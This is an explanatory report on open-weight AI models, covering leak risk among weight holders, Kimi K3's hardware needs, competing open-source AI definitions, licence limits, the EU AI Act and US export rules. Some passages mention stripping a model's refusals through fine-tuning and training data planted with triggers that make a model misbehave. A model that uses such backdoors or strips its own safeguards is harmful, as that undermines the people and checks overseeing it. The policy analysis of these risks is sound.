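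The value of p is invented, and leaks are unlikely to be independent, because real holders share software, suppliers and enemies. For example, suppose all the recipients store the weights with the same program. If the program is sound, nobody leaks, and if it has a flaw, every holder's p rises to 0.2%. If the two cases are equally likely, the average p is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak from 1,000 holders falls from 63% to about 43%. With 10,000 holders it is about 50% instead of near certainty. The chance falls because shared weaknesses make leaks cluster, and a second leak adds little to the public access created by the first.

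Holders also differ. If 49 of the fifty each have a leak probability of 0.1% and the last has one of 20%, the overall chance is about 24% instead of 5%, and almost all of that risk comes from one organisation. p probably rises with n too. A developer can inspect fifty recipients properly but would struggle to inspect 10,000, and an employee who thinks of leaking may feel safer if thousands of others could have done it.

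The formula also has no term for time. If p is each holder's chance of a leak in a single year, 1,000 holders have a 63% chance of at least one leak in the first year and over 99% within five years. The model may matter less by then, depending on how quickly others overtake it.

MIRI told NTIA that weights tend to be more secure when they are kept in fewer places, because the developer can protect each place better. Wider deployment, for instance on consumer devices, increases the number of people who could share the weights and the number of targets for thieves. In the formula, fewer locations reduce n and can also reduce p.

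The LLaMA and Mistral leaks show that p isn't zero, but estimating it would require knowing how many organisations have received weights in confidence and kept them secret. Companies rarely publish such arrangements. LLaMA's recipients were researchers with modest incentives to guard the file. A company that had paid for exclusive early access to a valuable model would presumably take more care, although Mistral's customer still failed to prevent a leak.

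### The hardware needed to run Kimi K3

The size of a weights file is roughly:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 1 trillion parameters therefore takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 0.5 terabytes at 4 bits. By the same formula, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 at 4 bits, but the actual file is 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot stores most of the weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, in which every group of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scaling factor. The scaling factors add a quarter of a bit per weight, which brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. Most of the remaining 0.07 terabytes comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stores at 16 bits.

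Moonshot posted the weights of K3's successor in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), but engineers have documented K3's requirements in unusual detail.

Keeping a copy is easy because the file fits on a 2-terabyte drive sold in computer shops. Downloading it at 100 megabits per second, a common home speed, takes about 35 hours, so someone who started on Friday evening would finish before the page in our example came down on Monday.

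Running K3 is much harder, because the computer needs quick access to all the weights. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights belong to separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. According to Moonshot's description in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, for each token the model selects 16 of its 896 experts and uses 104 billion of its parameters. This reduces the amount of calculation but does little to reduce the memory needed, since the next token may require different experts.

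Most operators keep the weights in the memory of accelerators, chips that specialise in the arithmetic that AI models need. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the makers of a widely used program for running models, and vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a set of tested configurations, describe several arrangements:

| Accelerators | Combined memory | Can they hold K3? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia B200 | about 1.5 TB | No |
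| 8 Nvidia B300 | about 2.3 TB | Yes, though vLLM says it barely fits |
| 8 AMD MI355X | about 2.3 TB | Yes |
| 16 Nvidia H200, in two machines | about 2.3 TB | Yes |
| 16 Nvidia B200 | about 3.1 TB | Yes |

The model uses the spare memory to keep track of the text it is working on. A business with many customers needs even more memory. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for production use, according to Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026).

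Few people own such machines, but companies rent them by the hour. Prices vary with the chip, the provider and the length of the contract, so the figures here use an illustrative rate of 5 dollars per accelerator-hour. At that rate, eight accelerators cost 40 dollars an hour, about 1,900 dollars for a 48-hour weekend and about 29,000 dollars for a month. Sixty-four cost about 230,000 dollars a month. Even at twice the rate, a small company, a university department or an organised criminal group could easily afford to run eight accelerators permanently, though most individuals could not.

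A cheaper option is an ordinary server with enough conventional memory to hold the weights, though this memory delivers them to the processor more slowly. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, or about 52 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Featherless, a company that hosts models, calculates that memory supplying 576 gigabytes a second would limit the model to about 11 tokens a second, and that the actual speed would be much lower. It considers this acceptable for a job that can run overnight but useless for an AI agent, which has to take many steps in succession.

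Compression can reduce the requirements, but less for K3 than for most models. As a user pointed out in a Hugging Face discussion, a 4-bit version of K3 would be no smaller, because Moonshot already publishes it at about 4 bits. Using fewer bits discards information that the model was trained to use, so the result is a somewhat different model. The rental marketplace Vast.ai, in *Kimi K3*, lists 1-bit and 2-bit versions that run on a single machine. By the formula above, these would take up at least 350 and 700 gigabytes, and more in practice, because their makers keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision.

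### Availability and accessibility

These requirements support a serious objection to the argument. Hugging Face told NTIA that availability is distinct from accessibility, because people without the necessary computers or skills can't use weights that are available to them. Solaiman and colleagues develop this idea in *Beyond Release* (2025), arguing that the debate over open and closed models focuses too much on whether a developer has released something, and that the effects on society depend more on who can use it.

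They divide access into three parts: resourcing, usability and utility. For K3, resourcing means having the accelerators or the money to rent them. Usability depends on the skill needed to set the model up. At K3's release, vLLM's software worked only as a prepared package because it depended on unfinished versions of other programs. Utility is whether the model does a given task well enough to be worth the trouble. A small model on a laptop may do better than K3 on resourcing and usability but worse on utility.

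Download figures suggest that these obstacles matter. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads they track. The AI Wire reports that models above 100 billion parameters account for only 1% of downloads on Hugging Face. Part of the difference arises because automated programs download small models repeatedly, but hardware probably explains some of it too.

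Defenders of the argument can reply that a single host can serve everyone, so the public doesn't need millions of suitable machines. Seven providers were selling access to K3 through OpenRouter soon after its release, and their customers need only an internet connection and a means of payment. Sharing also makes the model far cheaper. vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 accelerators. At the illustrative price, that user pays 80 dollars an hour for about 425,000 tokens, or nearly 190 dollars per million. If a small model drafts several tokens at once and K3 checks them together, the speed rises to 370 tokens a second and the cost falls to about 60 dollars per million. A host can reduce the cost much further by processing many customers' text at the same time and splitting the hourly price among them.

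The reply is right about ordinary use. Someone who wants K3 to write a program can use it through a host today, even if they could never run it at home. But hosted access brings back some of the control that public download removed. The host can log requests, refuse customers and add its own safeguards, and a government can give the host orders. Wide use through hosts also doesn't show that a model is open. ChatGPT is widely used, but the public can't download the models behind it.

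Public download still matters because no one controls who hosts the model. If six of the seven providers introduced strict monitoring, customers could move to the seventh, and a group with eight accelerators could run the model on its own hardware without telling anyone. The hardware requirement keeps most individuals from running K3 privately, but it is a much weaker barrier to organisations, including those that security officials worry about most.

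The barrier also weakens with time. Someone who stores the K3 file today can run it whenever suitable machines become affordable, and Moonshot can't stop them. The number of people who can run the model can therefore keep growing for years after its release. This makes the objection stronger against the claim that everyone can use a downloadable model now than against the claim that the model is widely available. A regulator who waited until ordinary people could run a dangerous model at home would be years too late to affect its release.

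### Encrypted weights and hardware locks

A developer could try to release a model's file without releasing the ability to use it. The most direct way is to encrypt the weights so that only someone with a secret key can recover them. Anyone might be able to download the encrypted file, but it is useless without the key. Calling the model open-weight would be misleading, because the public can't obtain the weights.

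That could change very quickly. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a sticky note. If one person published it, everyone who had saved the encrypted file would have the weights immediately. The leak formula then applies to the people who hold the key, and the number who hold the file determines how many could use the model on the day of the leak.

MIRI describes a related idea, the hardware-specific model, which would run only on certain restricted machines, such as an OpenAI model that works only on OpenAI's own chips. A thief who stole the weights would then need the chips too. One way to do this is to keep the decryption key inside the chip, so that the readable weights never leave it. This is most likely to work when the chips stay in the developer's own data centre. If the developer sells them to the public, attackers can spend as long as they like taking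 them apart, and the first one to extract the weights can post them for everybody else.

Researchers have also worked on "self-destructing" models, which are trained to be unusually difficult to fine-tune for specified harmful tasks. MIRI considers the research promising but limited, because it could only help with a model that doesn't already have the dangerous ability. If the original model can do the harmful task, people can misuse it without fine-tuning.

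MIRI concluded in 2024 that without methods like these, there is probably no way to regain control of widely available weights. The developer has to apply any such method before release. Moonshot could encrypt its next model, but people who already have K3 would keep an unencrypted copy.

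## What "open source" requires beyond a download

Anyone can keep a copy of Kimi K3, but Moonshot doesn't call the model "open source". The term comes from software, where programmers write source code and a program called a compiler turns it into machine instructions that people mostly can't read. Since 1998, "open source" has meant that anyone may use, study, change and share a program, and that anyone can get its source code. Nobody writes an AI model's weights by hand, so it is unclear what would count as the model's source code, and several organisations have proposed different answers.

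### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition for software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. A developer must release a system on terms that give everyone the freedom to:

1. use it for any purpose without asking permission;
2. study how it works and inspect its components;
3. modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
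4. share it with others, modified or not, for any purpose.

Permission to study and modify is worth little without the right materials. A software company could otherwise publish only a program's machine instructions, invite everybody to change them, and call the result open source. The software definition prevents this by requiring the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. For machine learning, the AI definition divides this preferred form into three parts:

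| Part | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|
| Parameters | The weights and other learned settings, on terms that the Initiative approves |
| Code | All the code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data, under an approved licence |
| Data information | A description of all the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system", with lists of where to get any data that is public or for sale |

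Data information does not always include the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes. Developers must share data that others may lawfully copy and reshare. For data that the public can inspect, and for data that people can obtain or buy, developers need only explain where to find it. They may withhold data they cannot share, such as patients' records, if they describe it in detail. A hospital could then use the description to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. For the first class, the definition itself requires only a list of publicly available data and where to get it, so a developer could follow the definition and still publish less than the answers require.

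A bare download doesn't meet the definition because it supplies only the parameters. A developer can't call the weights alone open source either, since "Open Source weights" must also come with the code and data information behind them. A permissive licence isn't enough. Mistral released Mixtral under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but Mixtral failed when volunteers tested existing models against the definition, as did Llama 2, Grok and Microsoft's Phi-2. The models that passed included OLMo, from the non-profit research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. The Open Source Initiative describes these results as part of the drafting process and does not certify individual models.

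A model can meet the definition however few people download it, provided the developer supplies all three parts on suitable terms. Weights released alone do not qualify, even if they are widely downloaded.

### Stricter and looser standards

The Free Software Foundation, which first formulated the four freedoms for software, wants more. Its preliminary statement of October 2024, summarized in its *Free Software Supporter* (2024), says that the software, training data and related scripts should all respect users' freedoms. Its slides for the 2025 FOSDEM conference add that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as adjust it.

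In the statement quoted by FOSS Force (2025), the Foundation says some developers may have valid moral reasons to withhold personal medical data. It would still call a system whose medical data is withheld nonfree, but it might excuse people for using the system to diagnose disease. The Foundation has not finished its criteria, and for now the Free Software Directory's *Machine Learning Team* page covers only the software in machine-learning applications.

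*The Model Openness Framework* sorts releases into grades instead of giving one verdict. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) lists 17 components in three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below:

- Class III, "Open Model", covers the architecture, the final weights and documents such as a technical report, test results and short descriptions of the model and its data.
- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and testing the model.
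- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them and copies of the weights from intermediate stages of training.

However, the framework gives no class to a release whose licence restricts how people may use the weights, no matter what else the developer publishes. The classes also don't match the Open Source AI Definition. A Class II release may lack the data-preparation code that the definition requires, and a release that meets the definition may lack the datasets needed for Class I.

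Two other proposals start from the weights alone and ask what would make them open. In *Toward an Open Weights Definition*, Meeker (2023), a technology licensing lawyer, announced a project with the investment firm OSS Capital to write licensing standards close to the four freedoms. Meeker thought developers needed a definition soon, so the project left out privacy, ethics and rights in the training data. On its repository page, Open-Weights' *Open Weights*, the project explains that people can't read or debug weights as they can source code, so the freedoms to study and modify are hard to carry over. The project's model licence, which appears in AboutCode's *Open Weights Permissive License Version 1.0.0*, lets recipients do anything intellectual property law would otherwise forbid, except use the licensor's trademarks or publicity rights.

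In January 2025 a group called the Open Source Alliance published a similar draft, OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)*, which it hoped would bridge the gap between closed and open-source models (Bridgwater, 2025, *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity*). The draft treats training data as a model's true source and reserves "open source" for models whose data is available and suitably licensed. Belshaw reproduces its ten criteria in *What do we mean when we talk about 'openness' in (generative) AI?*. The developer must offer the weights by some well-publicised means, preferably a free download, and may not discriminate against any group of people or field of use. Anyone who later receives a copy gets the same rights. The criteria rule out deliberately obfuscated weights, so an encrypted file without its key would presumably fail.

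This draft comes closest to the argument about public downloads, because it requires that people be able to find and get the weights, regardless of how many have done so. But unlike the argument, it also requires a licence that doesn't restrict use.

### The G7's four labels

Digital ministers from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, approved a common vocabulary on May 29, 2026. Open Source Initiative (2026) reports that its staff spent three months helping to draft it. The G7 text is non-binding. It describes openness as a spectrum and proposes four labels:

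| Label | Licence | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open-source | Required | All of it |
| Open Source AI | Open-source | Required | All of it, unless sharing is legally or technically impossible; the developer must then describe what is missing |
| Open Weights AI | Open-source | Not required | Not required |
| Weights Available AI | Restricts use, for example by purpose, place or commercial activity | Not required | Not required |

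All four labels require the weights and the code for running the model to be available free of charge. The G7 also wants anyone who calls a model open to state which components are available and whether restrictions apply. Its standard for "Open Source AI" is somewhat stricter than the Open Source AI Definition because it lets developers withhold data in fewer circumstances, as the Open Source Initiative notes.

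The G7, Meeker and the Open Source Alliance use "open weights" partly to describe a model's licence. In ordinary usage, the term means only that the public can get the weights, so Kimi K3 counts as open-weight, but its commercial conditions place it under the G7's "Weights Available" label. News headlines rarely distinguish the two meanings. From the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, a reader can learn that the weights are public, but not whether the licence limits their use.

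*The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the software-industry analysts at RedMonk, applies the labels to 68 models and classes 28 as closed, 20 as Open Weights AI and 20 as Weights Available AI. None qualifies for either open-source label. RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia, which come with data and code, because they are less competitive. The Open Source Initiative found a similar pattern among the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report. Half have a licence the Initiative approves, but that alone does not make them open-source AI.

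RedMonk concludes that the G7 has in effect replaced "open source AI" with "open weights". Companies may well do the same. But the unused labels still help a buyer see what the developers of all 40 downloadable models have withheld.

### Whether weights are more like freeware or source code

*Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024), a consumer-advocacy group's submission to NTIA, compares releasing weights alone to releasing compiled software as freeware, which anyone can run for free but whose maker keeps the source code. The comparison works well for transparency. In both cases the public gets a finished product without the materials that went into it, and can learn little about how it was made by inspecting it.

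The comparison with compiled freeware works less well for modification. Changing a compiled program without its source code has traditionally been slow, specialised work, and freeware licences often forbid it. Fine-tuning a model is routine, as the many derivatives of Qwen show.

Those derivatives are the best evidence for a rival view, that weights are themselves the form in which people prefer to modify a model. Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a free operating system, has to consider this view when deciding which models it can include. In its mailing-list discussion *Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), one participant reported hearing the view from several people active in machine learning, and another replied that training data is a preferred form too. Slides from OSPO Alliance (2025) record a related criticism of the Open Source AI Definition,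 that developers evidently don't need the original training code, since they have made thousands of Llama derivatives with new capabilities.

The form people prefer depends on the change they want to make. Someone who wants a model to write in a particular style, or to stop refusing certain requests, would start from the weights. The company that trained the model would probably do the same, because retraining costs far more.

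Marcus's *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* gives three examples where the weights aren't enough. A developer might want to test whether a model would be safer if its training had excluded Reddit. Another might want to train a legal model without common law, so that it doesn't confuse common law with statutes. A scientist might want to check whether the answers to a test were already in the training data. The scientist needs the data, and the developers need both the data and the training code. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, infers that developers often can't build what they want from open weights. That is hard to reconcile with the number of models derived from open weights, but his examples are sound.

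Few outsiders could afford to retrain a model as large as K3, even if its developer released everything. But the developer could retrain it, and the Open Source Initiative holds that open source should give everyone the same ability to modify a system as its original developers. By that standard, the weights are enough for most of the changes people make, but not for some important ones.

*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) found similar disagreements on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves. Some members insisted on the training code and datasets, while others thought open inference code was enough. One argued that open-source definitions have never required users to be able to rebuild a program's assets (its non-code files). More pragmatic members cared mainly about what they could do with what the developer had shared. The comparison with assets understates what weights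 do, because inference code can't produce a sensible sentence without trained weights, whereas a video game with different pictures is still recognisably the same game.

Other critics think the Open Source AI Definition asks for too little. Schneier, a security researcher, argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024) that training data is a neural network's source code because it is how the network gets programmed, so a definition that lets developers keep the data secret makes no sense. Schneier suggested calling such models "open weights". According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, objects that outsiders can't repeat the process that produced a model if they have only a substantially equivalent dataset rather than the original. Some members of Debian hold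 that most models that meet the definition would fail Debian's guidelines for the same reason.

The Open Source Initiative replies that training data differs from source code. Programmers write source code to specify what a program does, whereas a model acquires its abilities during training in ways that its makers often can't predict. The Initiative adds that the law may let a developer train on data but not redistribute it, so a definition that required all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and largely shut it out of fields such as medicine.

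The critics are right about verification. A developer's description of its data may be incomplete or wrong, and building an equivalent system from other data won't reveal whether the original dataset contained pirated books, or a few planted examples that make the model misbehave when triggered. The medical argument shows only that a model trained on private data can be worth having, which the Free Software Foundation accepts while still calling the model nonfree.

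The Initiative has a better case on modification. With the weights, the complete code and a good description of the data, an outsider can make nearly any change the developer could, although retraining might require some substitute data. The software definition doesn't require that users can reproduce a program exactly, either.

Neither side has had much success with the largest developers. The Initiative accepted a weaker data requirement partly so that open-source AI would not remain a niche, but the notable releases that Mozilla examined didn't meet even that one. The Software Freedom Conservancy calls its stricter standard for AI programming tools aspirational, because it found no available system that the public could reproduce.

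### Licence limits and Meta's 700 million users

A developer could publish all its code and data and still fall short of open source because of its licence. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require a company with more than 700 million monthly active users to get a separate licence from Meta. Forkast cites this as one reason the Open Source Initiative does not consider Llama fully open source. The Llama 2 licence counts users in the calendar month before the model's release, when only a handful of companies were that large, so a company that passes the threshold later keeps its rights.

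Whether Llama 2 is open depends partly on how many users a recipient already has, rather than on how many recipients there are. A social network with 800 million users would need Meta's permission even to download the model onto one machine, while ten million hobbyists could each download a copy for use only at home without needing permission.

The recipient count changes whenever somebody copies or deletes the file, but the 700 million threshold is part of the licence from the first day. Llama 2 therefore failed the test of use "without having to ask for permission" before anyone had downloaded it, and would still fail if no company of that size ever wanted the model. The clause doesn't affect availability. An engineer at an excluded company could find a copy as easily as anyone else, but the company couldn't lawfully build a product on it.

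Other developers have set different limits. In a talk for the Open Source Initiative, Gabriel Toscano of Duke University described a Qwen licence with a threshold of 100 million active users and a Llama 4 clause that bans use in the European Union. Some DeepSeek and Grok licences included acceptable-use policies, often on separate web pages that the developer can change. Toscano also found that nearly 60% of the models labelled "open" had no licence, so users couldn't easily tell what they were allowed to do.

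Standard open-source licences can't include limits like these. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) attributes this to the definition of open-source software, which forbids discrimination against any field of use. A ban on weapons research therefore disqualifies a licence, just as a cap on revenue does. Someone can support such a ban and, without contradiction, accept that the model isn't open source.

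The legal force of these limits is uncertain. Copyright requires human authorship, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* considers weights unlikely to qualify, although courts have not settled this. If copyright doesn't cover weights, a licence would work mainly as a contract, and someone who downloaded them from a third party's torrent might never have agreed to it. Enforcement is difficult in any case. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that the Chinese military used models whose licences explicitly prohibited such use, and concludes that access to the weights is a more pressing concern for governance than legal restrictions.

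Licences probably matter more to established companies, which are easier to sue. According to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*, device makers and software vendors won't build products on a model whose licence has conditions. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0, with no user threshold or acceptable-use policy. The licence can also affect a developer's legal duties. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source providers from some documentation requirements.

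### Six releases compared

The table applies the G7's criteria to six models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the source for the entries on Llama's code and data and on BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research project. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) classifies OLMo as open source and the DeepSeek and Kimi families as open weights.

| Model | Can the public download the weights? | Licence | Full training code | Training data | Label |
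|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Yes | Apache 2.0 | Published | Published | Open Source AI with Open Data |
| BLOOM | Yes | Forbids certain uses | Published | Published | Weights Available AI |
| Llama 4 | Yes, after accepting the licence | Meta's own, with the 700 million threshold | Withheld | Withheld | Weights Available AI |
| Muse Glimmer (2026) | Yes | Apache 2.0 | Withheld | Withheld | Open Weights AI |
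| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (2026) | Yes | MIT | Withheld | Withheld | Open Weights AI |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Yes | Moonshot's own, with commercial conditions | Withheld | Withheld | Weights Available AI |

All six models are publicly downloadable, but only OLMo is open source. BLOOM fits the G7's labels least well. Its developers published the kinds of data and code that Moonshot withholds for Kimi K3, yet because of its licence BLOOM gets the same label as Kimi K3 and a lower one than Muse Glimmer. This ranking makes sense to a company that wants to know what it may do with a model, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to inspect the training data. The Open Source Initiative thinks BLOOM would probably meet its definition if the legal terms changed, whereas Meta would have to publish much more about Muse Glimmer for it to qualify.

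People also disagree about models whose developers publish most of their materials. Marcus cites Nvidia's Nemotron as true open source, while Lambert places it partway along a spectrum because Nvidia releases a good amount of the data but not all of it. If the licence is suitable and the code is complete, whether Nemotron counts as open source under the G7's criteria would depend on whether Nvidia could lawfully and practically have shared the rest of the data.

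## How European and American law classify a downloadable model

Neither European nor American law has a single category of "open" model. Each rule applies to a particular event, such as the first supply of a model in Europe or its publication online, and has its own consequences. NTIA's definition of a widely available model had no legal effect because it appeared in a policy report. Uploading weights to a public page can both give a developer new duties under European law and take the weights outside American export controls.

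### Placing a model on the European market

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, since August 2, 2025. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text. A model that only plays chess does not qualify, however much computation its training used.

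Most duties fall on the model's provider, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes direct download. The guidelines give a first upload to a public repository as an example and treat the developer as the provider even if another company runs the site. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

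If the developer of the model with forty downloads was acting commercially, it became a provider when it uploaded the file on Friday, perhaps before anyone had downloaded it. Deleting the page on Monday wouldn't change this, because the model had already become available for the first time.

Placing a model on the market doesn't make it open in any of the usual senses. A developer also places a model on the market by offering hosted access or by copying it onto a single customer's machines. The developer that shared its weights with 10,000 organisations under contract is a provider too, if any of them is in the EU. Neither the number of recipients nor the difference between public download and restricted sharing affects whether a developer is a provider.

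The EU AI Act can apply to providers outside the EU, such as Moonshot in Beijing. A developer outside the EU can avoid becoming the provider by clearly excluding the European market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, that company becomes the model's provider. This is a practical reason for clauses such as the Llama 4 licence's ban on use in the EU.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to recall a model from the market. A recall could end hosted access within hours, but it wouldn't delete the forty downloaded copies.

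### The AI Act's open-source exemption

Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, exempts providers from some duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights, architecture and usage information public. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

| Duty | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
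|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers | No | Yes |

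The two duties that still apply to every model both concern training data. The European Commission explains that publishing weights under an open licence reveals little about the data, or about whether the developer respected copyright when collecting it. Public weights and documentation partly replace the paperwork that the exemption removes, but they don't substitute for these two duties.

To qualify, a licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The guidelines give examples of terms that disqualify one:

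- a limit to non-commercial or research use;
- a ban on redistribution;
- a threshold above which users need another licence, for instance a number of monthly active users;
- a requirement to buy a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Meta's Llama licences fail the licence condition because of their threshold of 700 million users. Kimi K3's licence also fails, because of its commercial conditions. GLM-5.3's licence probably fails too, because of a clause that applies above 10 billion dollars, even though the clause affects very few companies. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released under the MIT licence, meets the condition.

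The Commission's guidelines are less strict than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also requires code and detailed information about the training data. The guidelines also allow safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, if the terms are proportionate to the risk and don't unfairly target particular users. A licence that forbids certain uses, like BLOOM's, could therefore meet the Commission's guidelines without meeting the Initiative's definition, depending on the uses it forbids.

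A model can also lose the exemption because of how its developer makes money from it. The developer may sell optional support or premium features, but the model doesn't qualify if people can get it only through a paid service or through a free site that shows advertisements. The Commission treats demanding personal data much like charging a price, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. Before allowing a download, a developer can check users' identities if it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin, but it would lose the exemption if it required email addresses for marketing.

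An amendment to the EU's AI Act entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment postpones many duties for high-risk AI systems, adds prohibited practices and expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the main changes as adjustments to deadlines and supervision that keep the Act's basic approach. The 2025 guidelines are still the most detailed account of which licences qualify.

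### Models with systemic risk

A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so by this estimate it would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training. Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, so K3 is very likely above the threshold. If it is, Moonshot has all of these duties under any licence, including the MIT licence. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page confirms that transparency and an open-source licence are not sufficient reason to excuse such a model.

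A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training is finished. It can contest the classification by arguing that its model isn't among the most advanced, but not by pointing to safeguards, because the Commission counts those as ways of managing the risk. This rule is especially sensible for open-weight models, since anyone with a copy can train the safeguards away.

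The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. One criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the European market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. By coincidence, NTIA's lowest suggested threshold was also 10,000 entities. The European figure suits hosted services, whose customers have accounts. A BitTorrent release has no registered users, so thousands of European companies could use a model without any record that the number had reached 10,000.

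The duties also fit hosted models better. A provider must keep assessing and reducing systemic risks for as long as the model is on the market or in use. The developer of a downloadable model can keep testing it and can publish warnings or a corrected version, but can't make anyone install it. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to demonstrate compliance, includes measures against theft that apply only until the weights are publicly available for download.

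Most people who modify a model don't take on a provider's duties. Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the change is significant, and the suggested indicator is whether it used more than a third of the original training computation. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than anyone needs to remove a model's refusals. Because the one-third figure is only an indicator, the Commission could decide that removing safeguards changes the systemic risk enough to count. Unless it does, a person who strips the safeguards from a powerful model and posts the result has no duties as a provider, and the original developer can't control what they do.

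### "Published" in American export law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control what people may send from the United States to other countries. The regulations also cover some transfers inside the country. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in California, that may count as an export to the person's home country.

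The regulations don't apply to published technology or software. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, current to August 2026, treats technology or software as published when it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further ...". Its examples include documents in open libraries, unlimited distribution at a conference and posting on a public website. It sets no minimum number of readers or downloads, so a single public page can be enough.

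The licence also matters under American law, but the test there is whether people may pass the item on. The MIT licence easily meets that test, while a licence that bans redistribution probably doesn't, even if the file is on a public page. A licence that lets everyone share a model but forbids commercial use might pass, although it would fail the AI Act's test. It is less clear whether a licence restricts dissemination if it permits sharing only when the new user accepts the same conditions.

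The model with forty downloads would count as published if its licence let people share it, but the model under contract with 10,000 organisations would not, because each contract forbids passing the weights on. The regulation doesn't address what happens when a developer takes a page down. Its wording covers items that someone "has" made available, which suggests that the model would stay published, and it would be odd for a file that people may freely share to become controlled again because its original page had gone.

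Publication doesn't always end control under the regulations. One exception covers certain encryption software, which remains subject to them after publication unless it meets extra conditions. Another covers files posted online that are ready for a 3D printer or similar machine to use in making a gun. BIS has no such exception for AI models.

### The January 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, and exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the bureau's reason for the exemption, that the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The word "currently" left the bureau room to decide otherwise about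 a later model.

Because of the exemption, a developer that needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to one laboratory in China could have published them for everyone, including that laboratory, without one. The distinction makes sense if publishing a model has wide benefits, such as outside research and competition, while a private transfer benefits mainly the recipient. It makes much less sense if the model is too dangerous for the recipient to have.

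The rule also covered weights that foreign companies had trained on American-controlled hardware, unless the companies published them. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this gave foreign developers who disliked American control a further incentive to make their models open.

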